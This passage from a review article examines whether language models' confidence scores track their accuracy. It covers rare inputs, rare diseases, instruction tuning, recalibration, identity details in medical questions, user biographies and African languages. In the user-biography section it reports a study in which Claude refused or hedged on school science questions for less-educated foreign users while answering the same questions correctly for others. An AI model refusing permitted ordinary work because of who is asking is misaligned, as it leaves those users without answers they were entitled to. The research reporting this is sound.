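The theorem explains only part of the experimental results. In the proof, the gap between confidence and accuracy at a given confidence is the same wherever the input lies, and distant inputs have larger gaps because they tend to get higher confidence. One recalibration curve could correct those gaps, but not the ones in the experiments, where predictions on images from sparse regions were less accurate even at equal confidence. The key step of the proof also covers confidence only up to about 73%, while language models often report 90% or more.

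Other assumptions of the theorem also fail for language models. Text does not follow a bell-shaped distribution around a centre, and nobody knows the correct form of the model. In the theorem, more data helps because it comes from the same distribution as the inputs, but another billion pages about common diseases may teach a language model little about a rare one. After a language model has learned from text, developers also train it further, which changes its confidence.

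### Confidence falls on rare inputs, but too little

There is good evidence that models react to unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best constant answer, the one a model would give if it could not see the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that means 10% for each, so confidence falls. This seems to happen because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so constants that don't depend on the input determine the output. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, such as images altered to fool the model.

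Language models show signs of this too. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the model LLaDA's average confidence was 0.88 on the most frequent tokens and 0.68 on the rarest. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies internal features in the small model Gemma 2 2B that respond to whether the model can recall facts about the person or thing in the text.

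In logistic regression, confidence rises with distance from the centre, so these results count against the theorem as a description of large networks. But they do not settle whether confidence falls as much as accuracy does. The results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues for Alpaca-7B, an early open language model, allow a rough check. The model sorted news articles by topic (AG News), film reviews by sentiment (IMDB) and questions by the type of answer they need (TREC). If all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE:

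| Task | Accuracy, most typical → most atypical quarter | Implied confidence | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 68.1% → 58.0% | 86.1% → 78.2% | 10.1 points | 7.9 points |
| IMDB | 88.7% → 75.6% | 91.0% → 81.9% | 13.1 points | 9.1 points |
| TREC | 74.4% → 54.4% | 88.3% → 75.1% | 20.0 points | 13.2 points |

On all three tasks, confidence fell about two thirds to four fifths as much as accuracy. The TREC figures are rough because the test is small, and on TREC and AG News the error did not rise steadily from quarter to quarter. Literature reviews describe the same pattern. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models make more errors on less popular facts without a proportional fall in confidence. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which every model was overconfident, by 20 to 60 points, and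 confidence fell more slowly than accuracy.

A model can therefore be less confident on rare inputs than on common ones and still be more overconfident on them. Its confidence helps to tell rare questions from common ones, but someone who asks a rare question and takes the number literally will trust the answer too much.

### Rare facts

When a model doesn't know a rare fact, it often gives a wrong answer that is well known or closely associated with the question. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. Confidence came from token probabilities, and an entity's popularity was the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.765.

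The pattern was clearest for basketball players. When GPT-3.5 named the wrong birthplace, the median popularity of the cities it gave was 186, compared with 75 for the true birthplaces. It also repeated the same cities often, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. For films, the wrong directors were less popular than the right ones, with medians of 5 and 21, so popularity cannot explain all the errors. Some probably come from association, as when a model names a film's producer instead of its director. Among GPT-3.5's wrong answers, confidence rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the answer and the subject of the question. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but only 0.04 for basketball, where players and cities rarely appear together. In the Qwen2.5 family, the link for films and songs was no weaker in larger models.

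Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, varied the popularity of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Across 22 open models, accuracy fell from 45% when the chosen option was obscure to 3% when it was famous. Much of that drop was by design, because the researchers often made the wrong options more famous than the right one. But average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was.

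Famous wrong options did not always cause more errors than random ones. Llama-3-8B answered 44.9% of one question set correctly with random wrong options and 45.5% with famous ones. Two newer models did worse with famous options, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. Abdallah and colleagues did not measure these two models' confidence, so the result shows only that they too are more likely to choose a wrong answer when it is famous.

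### Rare diseases

Accuracy on rare diseases is often poor. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* compares four models on a common lung disease and a rare disease. The models did well on the common disease, but their results on the rare one were much lower and more variable, even with complete case information.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tests whether confidence can identify the rare-disease cases that a model gets right. Small language models got at most 3% to 28% right among the tenth of cases with the highest stated confidence. Systems that started with a retriever, a tool that searches for matching diseases, got 74% to 83% right among the tenth with the largest retriever margin, which is the best match's lead over the next.

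Low accuracy limits what any confidence score can do here. If a model is right in a share p of all cases, then among the most confident share c it can be right at most

$$\min(1,\; p/c)$$

of the time. With 2% accuracy, even a perfect ranking would leave at least 80% errors in the top tenth. Verbalised confidence was also too coarse to select a tenth of the cases. It took only 5 to 14 distinct values, and for one model, Qwen-32B, all 90 cases would have had to come from 140 with the same score. The retriever's margin took 682 values.

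### Instruction tuning raises confidence more than knowledge

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on example requests and answers, which is called *instruction tuning*, and often on human ratings of its replies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and less well calibrated afterward, even when accuracy improves. One reason they give is that most benchmarks award zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. This incentive matters most on rare questions, where models more often have to guess.

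*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence after instruction tuning whichever dataset the developers had used. A follow-up by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, asks what happens in languages that the tuning data does not contain. They tuned three small open models and gave them the same multiple-choice questions in many languages. Averaged over the 42 languages of one test, GlobalMMLU, tuning on a dataset called OpenHermes had these effects:

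| Model | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after | ECE after tuning with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% → 37.2% | 0.051 → 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% → 37.2% | 0.041 → 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% → 43.9% | 0.023 → 0.071 | 0.032 |

Yoruba, a West African language, was absent from the tuning data. Accuracy in Yoruba stayed the same after tuning, but confidence rose. Tuning seems to teach a model to commit to one answer, and this tendency carries over to other languages more easily than knowledge does. Huang and colleagues point to a more technical cause. They note that tuning can make a model's internal representations of different inputs more alike, which earlier theoretical work links to worse calibration.

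The results on their other test, MMLU-ProX, are less uniform. After tuning, average accuracy over its 29 languages rose by 4 to 12 points. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13, so tuning does not always worsen calibration.

*Label smoothing* trains the model to give the right token a probability of about 90%, instead of 100%, and to spread the rest evenly over the alternatives. This lowered ECE for every model on both tests, with almost no loss of accuracy, and it needed no tuning data in the rarer languages.

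The effect of tuning also depends on the kind of confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds that tuning generally improves the ranking quality of token-probability and sampling confidence but worsens their calibration. Tuning improves the calibration of verbalised confidence overall, partly because the model has to follow instructions to state a number at all. Tuned models also favour their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some wrong answers a confidence close to 0 when the user proposed them, and up to 60% when the model appeared to have written them.

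### Recalibration with atypicality

If overconfidence grows with atypicality, the correction should depend on atypicality too. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each band of inputs, the more atypical bands needed higher ones. Their method, atypicality-aware recalibration, replaces the separate temperatures with a smooth curve:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \varphi(a(x)) \, \log P(y \mid x) + S_y + \text{constant}$$

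The factor φ is a quadratic function of atypicality, and a smaller φ works like a higher temperature. The term S_y raises or lowers the score of class y for every input. With C classes, there are C + 3 numbers to fit using marked answers.

On the most atypical fifth of ImageNet photos, temperature scaling reduced ResNet50's ECE from 0.078 to 0.049, and the new method reduced it to 0.031. But the new method did slightly worse than temperature scaling with a different network on the most atypical fifth of CIFAR-100, another image collection, where the ECE was 0.109 with the new method and 0.105 with temperature scaling.

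In a version of ImageNet with some very rare classes, the method raised accuracy on the rarest fifth of the classes from 11.3% to 31.8% and reduced their ECE from 0.324 to 0.082. But accuracy on the most common fifth fell from 71.6% to 62.7%. Average accuracy over all five groups still rose, from 44% to 50%, because every class had the same number of test images. For a service whose users mostly need the common classes, the same change could reduce overall accuracy.

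For Alpaca-7B on news articles, ECE in the most atypical quarter fell from 0.202 to 0.028 and accuracy rose from 58.0% to 71.5%. Accuracy also rose in the most typical quarter, from 68.1% to 76.0%. So some of the gain probably comes from S_y, which corrects a general preference for certain labels, and not from atypicality.

Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, tried a version for models whose token probabilities are not available. They asked four commercial models to answer medical exam questions, state a confidence and rate from 0 to 1 how typical each scenario was. They multiplied the confidence by e^(A − 1), where A is the typicality rating. This reduced ECE for all four models on all three tests, in one case from 0.351 to 0.084.

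Yet for GPT-3.5, the model examined most closely, these ratings had no consistent relation to accuracy or calibration error. The multiplier cannot exceed 1, so it can only lower confidence, which helps any model that is generally overconfident. Ranking quality fell in nine of the twelve combinations of model and test. The method mostly corrected the overall level of confidence, and the results give little reason to think the models could tell which cases were atypical in a way that mattered.

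### Skin tones without group labels

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also applied their method to a classifier that sorts photos of skin conditions into nine types. The method did not use the photos' skin-tone labels. With it, the lowest accuracy for any skin-tone group was 69%, compared with a highest group accuracy of 63% under ordinary temperature scaling. The highest ECE for any group was 0.072, close to the lowest group ECE under temperature scaling, 0.062.

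Fitting a separate temperature for each skin tone, which does use the labels, worked no better than fitting a single temperature for everyone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest the groups were too small, with only 555 marked photos for the two darkest tones.

The result shows that a correction can help several groups without information about who belongs to them. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because always answering "inflammatory" would be right for 66% of the photos in the dataset (10,886 of 16,577). Part of the gain may come from choosing this most common class more often, since S_y, unlike temperature scaling, can change which class has the highest probability.

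### Atypical inputs and demographic minorities

If a member of a small religious minority asks how to reset a router without mentioning their religion, the prompt is typical, and nothing in the text would make the model more overconfident for them than for anyone else. People in large groups can also write atypical prompts, such as a man from the majority population who asks about a metabolic disorder that affects one person in 100,000. Older people make up a large share of patients, but as Qin and colleagues note, their illnesses often lack the textbook symptoms.

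An atypicality score can therefore miss a minority whose questions look ordinary, and it can flag people no demographic audit would examine. It also cannot flag the man who didn't mention his heart disease, because his question is a very common one.

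## What happens to confidence when the question mentions a person's identity

Some questions reveal part of a person's identity. Medical notes often record a patient's sexual orientation or religion, and people tell chatbots about their schooling or where they come from. Researchers can measure the effect of such a detail by adding it to a question whose right answer does not depend on it. If the model's accuracy then falls, a usable confidence score should fall by about as much.

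### One added sentence in a medical exam question

Testoni and Calixto ran the most direct test. They took 2,364 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each describing an adult patient and offering four answers. Just before the final question they inserted a sentence such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Muslim", or one that combined the two. Nine models answered each version ten times, and the agreement among a model's ten answers served as its confidence. Accuracy in the main results is based on one answer picked at random, because a user would normally see only one. The Brier score, ECE and ranking quality are calculated from the majority answer.

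Adding the sentence about being homosexual changed the results as follows:

| Model | Accuracy (points) | Confidence (points) | Brier score | ECE | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.33 | −1.31 | +3.7% | +0.019 | +0.005 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.39 | −2.73 | +3.2% | +0.019 | +0.011 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | −2.37 | −1.75 | +14.1% | +0.036 | −0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.62 | −3.43 | +5.1% | +0.008 | −0.007 |
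| Qwen3-30B | −0.97 | −1.17 | +6.0% | +0.010 | −0.009 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.92 | −2.56 | +29.3% | +0.019 | −0.022 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −7.21 | −5.49 | +32.0% | +0.019 | −0.032 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −3.05 | −0.13 | +10.8% | +0.015 | −0.009 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.35 | −1.27 | +6.0% | 0.000 | +0.003 |

When a sentence mentioning a person's identity was added to the question, confidence fell about as much as accuracy in most models. Across the nine models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points and confidence by 2.2, and in seven of them the two changes were within a point of each other. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model adapted to medicine, lost 7.2 points of accuracy and 5.5 of confidence. GPT-4.1-mini lost three points of accuracy and almost no confidence. Its confidence was already 13 points above its accuracy on the original questions, and the added sentence widened the gap to 16.

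Some of the drop comes from adding any sentence to the question. "The patient identifies as heterosexual" lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average and confidence by 0.9. The difference between the two sentences' effects is therefore a better estimate of the effect of the word "homosexual". It averages about 1.5 points for accuracy and 1.3 points for confidence. For GPT-5.1, the difference in accuracy is 0.55 points, or 13 questions out of 2,364.

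### Why the Brier score got worse anyway

A Brier score rises when a model makes more mistakes as well as when its calibration worsens, so the higher scores don't prove Testoni and Calixto's claim that confidence fell too little to keep the models calibrated. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81.4%. This raises one term of the score, accuracy times error rate, by 0.019, from 0.132 to 0.151, while the whole score rose by about 0.023. Lower accuracy could therefore explain most of the change, although the comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from single answers and the Brier score from majority answers.

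The percentages also make the stronger models look worse than they are. Llama-3.1-70B's Brier score rose 29%, but from only 0.08. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's score rose 14% from 0.21, a larger absolute increase of about 0.030.

The ECE figures are better evidence that calibration got slightly worse. ECE rose by less than 0.02 in seven models and by 0.036 in Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, and it did not change in GPT-5.1. Ranking quality, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell most in OpenBioLLM-70B, from 0.901 to 0.869, but was still higher than in any other model. GPT-5.1's ranking quality hardly changed, though it rose by 0.037 with the sentence identifying the person as heterosexual, which is hard to explain as an effect of bias.

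### What a matching fall can hide

Average confidence can fall by as much as accuracy does, even when confidence stays high on the new mistakes. Suppose a model answers each of 200 questions ten times and gives the same right answer every time, so its confidence is always 1. After someone adds an identity sentence, the model gives seven right answers and three wrong ones on each of ten questions. On three other questions, it gives the same wrong answer all ten times.

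A user who sees one answer per question now gets six wrong answers on average, three from the wavering questions and three from the switched ones. Accuracy has fallen by 3 points. Average confidence has fallen by 2.2 points, entirely because confidence on the ten wavering questions has dropped to 0.56. Confidence on the three switched questions is still 1, so the three patients who most need a warning do not get one, even though these averages are close to those of the nine models. A model that mostly switches and seldom wavers would have results like GPT-4.1-mini's.

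Testoni and Calixto describe a case in which GPT-5.1 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The patient had cirrhosis and failing kidneys, and the model correctly answered hepatorenal syndrome, in which advanced liver disease causes the kidneys to fail. When the researchers added that the patient was homosexual, the model instead attributed the kidney failure to damage from HIV, which nothing in the description supported. Its confidence stayed high, so a rule that passes low-confidence answers to a doctor would not have caught the mistake. Testoni and Calixto present the case as an illustration and call for clinicians to find out how common such cases are.

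The case comes from a follow-up in which three models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options. GPT-5-mini rephrased the questions, grouped the answers by meaning and judged whether they were correct. An intensive-care doctor checked 82 of the judgements and agreed with 89% of them. The rate of judging errors is larger than the effect, but the errors should affect all versions of a question about equally.

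| Model | Accuracy, original | Confidence, original | Change in accuracy, "homosexual" | Change in confidence, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69.3% | 90.2% | −3.81 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.5% | 87.9% | −1.82 | −1.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.1% | 70.8% | −3.56 | −3.93 |

Removing the answer options increased GPT-5.1's overconfidence far more than adding the identity sentence did. The model's confidence was 3 points above its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and 21 points above it on the open-ended ones. The identity sentence widened that gap by another 1.5 points. A doctor who took the confidence score literally would overestimate the model's reliability for every patient, and slightly more for gay patients.

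### Does the effect depend on the wording?

Real notes rarely announce a patient's sexual orientation in a separate sentence at the end. Testoni and Calixto therefore tried moving the information to the start, as in "A 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual comes to the physician". In the four models they tested, this cut the fall in accuracy to roughly half:

| Model | Separate sentence: heterosexual / homosexual | In the opening phrase: heterosexual / homosexual |
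|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −1.52 / −3.39 | −0.08 / −1.99 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −2.65 / −7.21 | −1.97 / −3.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.74 / −2.92 | −0.47 / −1.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 / −3.05 | +0.04 / −1.48 |

However, in three of the four models, the difference between "heterosexual" and "homosexual" was about the same in both positions, at one to two points. The odd placement seems to explain much of the total fall but little of the difference between the two groups. The exception is OpenBioLLM-70B, where the difference shrank from 4.6 points to 1.5. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" gave similar results.

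The kind of confidence matters more, but its effect depends on the model. Testoni and Calixto tested token-probability confidence, which takes less compute than sampling, on four of the models. It fell by 2.4 points for OpenBioLLM-70B and 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B, while sampling confidence fell by 5.5 and 2.6. These smaller drops, which were also below the drop in accuracy in the main results, give users less warning that accuracy has fallen. Token-probability confidence rose slightly for Llama-3.2-3B. For Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, it gave more warning than sampling confidence, falling by 4.0 points, more than twice as much.

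Another objection is that the inserted detail may be medically relevant. HIV is more common among gay men, so a model can reasonably consider it a little more likely after reading the sentence. The model's mistake in the kidney case was letting that outweigh the cirrhosis. The researchers also tested 423 questions about psychiatry and substance use, where studies have found higher rates of illness among sexual minorities. If real medical associations caused the effect, it should be strongest there, but the two sentences had similar effects. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's accuracy, for example, fell by 4.3 points with "heterosexual" and 5.0 with "homosexual". The sample is small, but the result counts against medical relevance as the main cause.

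None of the nine models reasoned in writing before answering, and GPT-5.1 ran without its reasoning mode. Reasoning might help a model dismiss an irrelevant detail, or give it more opportunity to build an argument on that detail. The results therefore do not show how newer reasoning models behave.

### Two identities in the same question

Testoni and Calixto conclude that mentioning both sexual orientation and religion often does more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For example, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 2.4 points for "homosexual", 1.1 for "Catholic" and 5.6 for both.

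In the paper's own results, however, adding a religious label to "homosexual" usually did not lower accuracy by more than the sum of the separate changes. It did so in only eight of 27 combinations (nine models, each with the labels Catholic, Muslim and atheist), and none of the eight involved the two GPT models or the two 70B models. In OpenBioLLM-70B, adding "Muslim" to "homosexual" reduced the accuracy loss from 7.2 points to 2.7. The effects of combined identities are hard to predict from the effects of the separate ones.

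An audit of confidence can mislead if it checks each identity separately. For gay Catholic patients, adding the results of separate checks on gay patients and on Catholic patients would have missed more than a third of the fall in accuracy in Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and exaggerated the fall in OpenBioLLM-70B. Checking the combined group requires marked answers for that group, and there are fewer of those.

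### Pronouns and occupations

Other research gives a model sentences about two people with different occupations and asks which of them a pronoun refers to. *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind called WinoIdentity. It adds one of 25 descriptions, such as "young", "immigrant", "transgender" or "poor", to the occupations in 1,575 sentences from WinoBias. With two pronouns, three placements of the description and a version without one for comparison, the test has 245,700 prompts.

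Each prompt ends with a phrase like "The pronoun she refers to the", and the researchers read off the probability of each occupation as the next word. Their measure, coreference confidence, is

$$P(\text{right occupation}) - P(\text{wrong occupation})$$

They average it for each subgroup, such as poor women or rich men, and report the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup. The largest difference was 0.40, in Mistral-7B, between subgroups defined by gender and economic status. Llama-3-70B reached 0.38 on the same attribute. Differences by religion were at most 0.11 in any of the five models. Pythia-12B had the smallest differences, mainly because it did badly at the task for every subgroup.

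Some of the results follow stereotypes closely. When the right answer was "mechanic" and the pronoun was female, Mistral-7B's average score was −0.07, so the model slightly favored the other occupation. The score fell to −0.11 when the sentence described the mechanic as transgender and to −0.24 when it described the mechanic as gay.

The measure that Arif Khan and colleagues use combines confidence with correctness, although they describe the differences as gaps in confidence. An underconfident model that always assigns 70% probability to the right occupation and 30% to the wrong one scores 0.4. An overconfident model that is completely certain every time, but right in only 70% of the sentences, gets the same score. A low score for a group therefore shows that the model serves that group worse, but not whether a user could tell this from the model's confidence.

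The scores may also fall for the more mundane reason that the added description changes which word is likely to come next. If the sentence mentions a "young nurse", a model might continue "refers to the" with "young" before "nurse", which lowers the probability of "nurse" as the next word even though the model has identified the right person. This would fit the finding that scores also fell for descriptions such as "White" and "cisgender", which Arif Khan and colleagues interpret as a sign that models rely on memorised sentences. The effect of word order cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also differed between subgroups.

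Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, treat right and wrong answers separately. They compare the same sentence with a male and a female pronoun. For each version, they compute the model's certainty c from the entropy H of its probabilities over k possible answers:

$$c = \frac{k - 2^{H}}{k-1}$$

With two occupations, an even split gives a certainty of 0 and a completely sure answer gives 1. The certainty counts as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Calling the result D, the fairness score for the pair, UCerF, is

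$$U = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|D_{\text{male}} - D_{\text{female}}|$$

In one test sentence, a physician compliments a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness. With "her", Falcon-40B gave "nurse" 83.0% and "physician" 1.7%. With "his", it gave them 38.6% and 37.1%. The model chose the correct answer, "nurse", both times, so a comparison of error rates finds no difference. But D is 0.90 with "her" and 0 with "his", which gives a UCerF of only 0.55.

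Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write new sentences, which people then checked, and kept 31,756. They tested ten open models on these sentences and on WinoBias. On WinoBias, Mistral-7B ranked fourth in accuracy, at 87.5%, but ninth in fairness as measured by UCerF, because it was often confident in its stereotyped mistakes. On the new sentences, Pythia-1B was the fairest model by UCerF and also the least accurate. It was right 64.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two occupations.

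UCerF compares the groups with each other but does not compare confidence with accuracy, so a model that is certain and wrong for both pronouns gets a perfect score of 1. The measure can show that a model is less certain about nurses called "he" than about nurses called "she", but a good score does not mean that either group can rely on the model's confidence.

### When the right answer is a stereotype

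*The Confidence Trap* looks more like a calibration study, because it computes ECE separately for male and female pronouns. But its labels come from three people and an expert, who voted on which pronoun fits the stereotype in each sentence. In one example, a surgeon calls a nurse and instructs "her" or "him" to prepare for surgery. Neither pronoun is wrong, but the paper counts the model as correct if it prefers the stereotypical one.

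Gender-ECE, the study's new measure, is the average of two ECEs, one for cases where the model prefers the male pronoun and one for cases where it prefers the female. A low value means that the probability the model gives a pronoun is close to how often annotators choose it. A model with no gender bias would give each pronoun a probability of 50%, match the stereotype about half the time and score close to zero. A model that gives the stereotypical pronoun a probability of 80% and matches the annotators 80% of the time would also score close to zero, so the measure cannot distinguish an unbiased model from a strongly stereotyped one.

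One of the six models, Gemma-2-9B, showed a clear bias on WinoBias. It was very confident but matched the annotators only 51% of the time. Its expected calibration error was 0.067 on sentences labelled male and 0.895 on those labelled female, so it apparently preferred the male pronoun almost regardless of the occupation. This finding is useful, but it concerns which words the model favours rather than its confidence in correct answers.

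The study also recalibrated the models, which cut ECE to about a third of its former value. The labels count stereotypical choices as correct, so when GPT-J-6B's "accuracy" rose from 69.2% to 76.9%, its choices had become more stereotypical. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy here reflects human bias and that recalibration does not remove that bias.

### Real people in court cases

Adding an identity label to a question tests only the effect of that label, but real people differ in other ways too. In *Fairness Beyond Performance*, T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury (2025) trained small classifiers on real cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Chinese courts. The cases included information about the people and places involved. The classifiers predicted outcomes such as which human rights a state had violated or whether the Swiss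 court would approve a request.

The study reports how often a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the ranking quality within each group. The other measure below, macro-F1, is a form of accuracy that gives every category equal weight.

| Court and group | Share of training cases | Macro-F1 | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| European, applicant up to 35 | 14% | 42.9 | 0.74 |
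| European, applicant 35 to 64 | 68% | 51.0 | 0.91 |
| European, applicant 65 or older | 18% | 49.1 | 0.79 |
| European, male applicant | 77% | 48.2 | 0.90 |
| European, female applicant | 23% | 45.1 | 0.87 |
| Swiss, decision in German | 60% | 68.8 | 0.79 |
| Swiss, decision in French | 35% | 71.4 | 0.75 |
| Swiss, decision in Italian | 5% | 64.1 | 0.82 |
| Chinese, male defendant | 92% | 59.1 | 0.69 |
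| Chinese, female defendant | 8% | 59.6 | 0.70 |

For the European cases, confidence worked best for the largest age group and clearly worse for the young and the old. If a lawyer used it to decide which predictions to check, it would help much more with a 50-year-old applicant than with a 30-year-old. The figures for small groups are uncertain because the test set has only 1,000 cases. In the Chinese data, there was almost no difference between men and women. In the Swiss data, Italian-language cases were the rarest and had the lowest macro-F1 of the three languages, but the best confidence ranking. Group size and accuracy are therefore poor guides to whether confidence will work for a group.

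T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury's data also do not support their claim that well-represented groups often get overconfident predictions. They base the claim on these groups having a larger area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases the model answers. That area depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it cannot show whether the scores are too high. The reported areas also seem to grow with the number of cases. The area for Chinese men is 12.5 times the area for Chinese women, and the training data include 11.5 times as many Chinese men as Chinese women.

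The researchers also tested six training methods designed to make a model treat groups more equally. For the Chinese regions, all six narrowed the differences in macro-F1, but none narrowed the differences in ranking quality. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore believe that a group's problem is solved when the model's confidence for that group is no more useful than before. Further training on legal text before the classification task helped more. In the European cases, it raised ranking quality from 0.82 to 0.87 for women and from 0.87 to 0.90 for men.

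### Users who describe themselves

A prompt can also include information about the person asking the question. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of an invented user before multiple-choice questions. Some users had a doctorate and others had little schooling, and only some wrote fluent English. The questions came from SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

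Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography. When the biographies varied only in education and country, its accuracy fell to 91.7% for an American with little education and 69.3% for an Iranian with little education. It was 94.8% for an Iranian with a good education, so nationality alone made little difference. GPT-4 stayed between 95% and 97% for everyone in this comparison. Llama 3-8B did much worse on the science questions with any of the four biographies, but on TruthfulQA it scored higher for the less educated Iranian (50.1%) than with no biography (44.1%).

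Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the final version of their paper in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. Some of the biographies are also close to caricature. One describes Alexei, from a small Russian village, who fishes, repairs old cars and writes in broken English. Real users rarely describe themselves this way, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may gather much the same information.

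The study measures accuracy and refusals but not confidence, so it can't establish whether a model's stated confidence would fall along with its accuracy. If confidence stayed at 95% while accuracy fell to 69%, the model would be overconfident by 26 points for less educated Iranian users, far more than anything the sentence about sexual orientation caused. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from refusals, which don't count as correct. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

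Some of these refusals were a kind of hedging. In one, Claude wrote "I don't think I can provide a confident answer to this question" and gave the user's life in a small village as the reason. Yet Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude withheld answers from such users that it gave correctly to others. A user cannot treat this doubt as a sign that the answer is likely to be wrong, because it depends on who is asking.

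## Confidence in less-resourced languages and dialects

Writing to a model in Yoruba or Wolof changes the whole prompt, not just a sentence about the user. These languages are *less-resourced*, meaning that models have little text in them to learn from. Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 did much worse in less-resourced languages than in well-resourced ones and overstated its confidence in both. Exaggerated confidence would still be usable if, within each language, right answers got higher confidence scores than wrong ones.

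### Sixteen African languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested ten open models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) in English and 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Ewe. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions that professionals translated from English. Each model answered every question four times, with the options rotated so that a preference for one position averaged out. Three other models, adapted by their developers to African languages, did no better than guessing even in English, and Grimbly left them out.

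Most of the analysis covers seven models, shown here with token-probability confidence and the average over the African languages:

| Model | Accuracy, English / African | ECE, English / African | Ranking quality, English / African | Coverage at the English error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 55% / 31% | 0.41 / 0.60 | 0.728 / 0.544 | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% / 33% | 0.24 / 0.47 | 0.766 / 0.579 | 4% |
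| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% / 34% | 0.27 / 0.50 | 0.818 / 0.575 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% / 33% | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.792 / 0.604 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% / 38% | 0.25 / 0.41 | 0.836 / 0.630 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% / 39% | 0.15 / 0.48 | 0.895 / 0.631 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% / 40% | 0.14 / 0.30 | 0.878 / 0.631 | 9% |

Average ranking quality was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same expected calibration error (ECE) in both, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much less reliably in the African languages.

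In both Qwen families, the gap in ranking quality between English and the African languages was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 or 8 billion, because size helped much more in English. Sampling confidence behaved much like token probability, and raising the number of samples from ten to forty improved ranking quality in the African languages by at most 0.024.

### Stated confidence in African languages

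In the African languages, verbalised confidence was worse calibrated than token-probability confidence, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429. In English, both had an ECE of 0.231. Verbalised confidence also ranked answers less well, scoring 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages, where it was hardly better than chance.

Asking a model for its confidence can also change its answer. The two prompts led to the same answer in only 73% of the African cases, so some of the extra error might come from different answers. But when Grimbly kept only the cases where the answers matched, verbalised ECE was still higher by 0.105.

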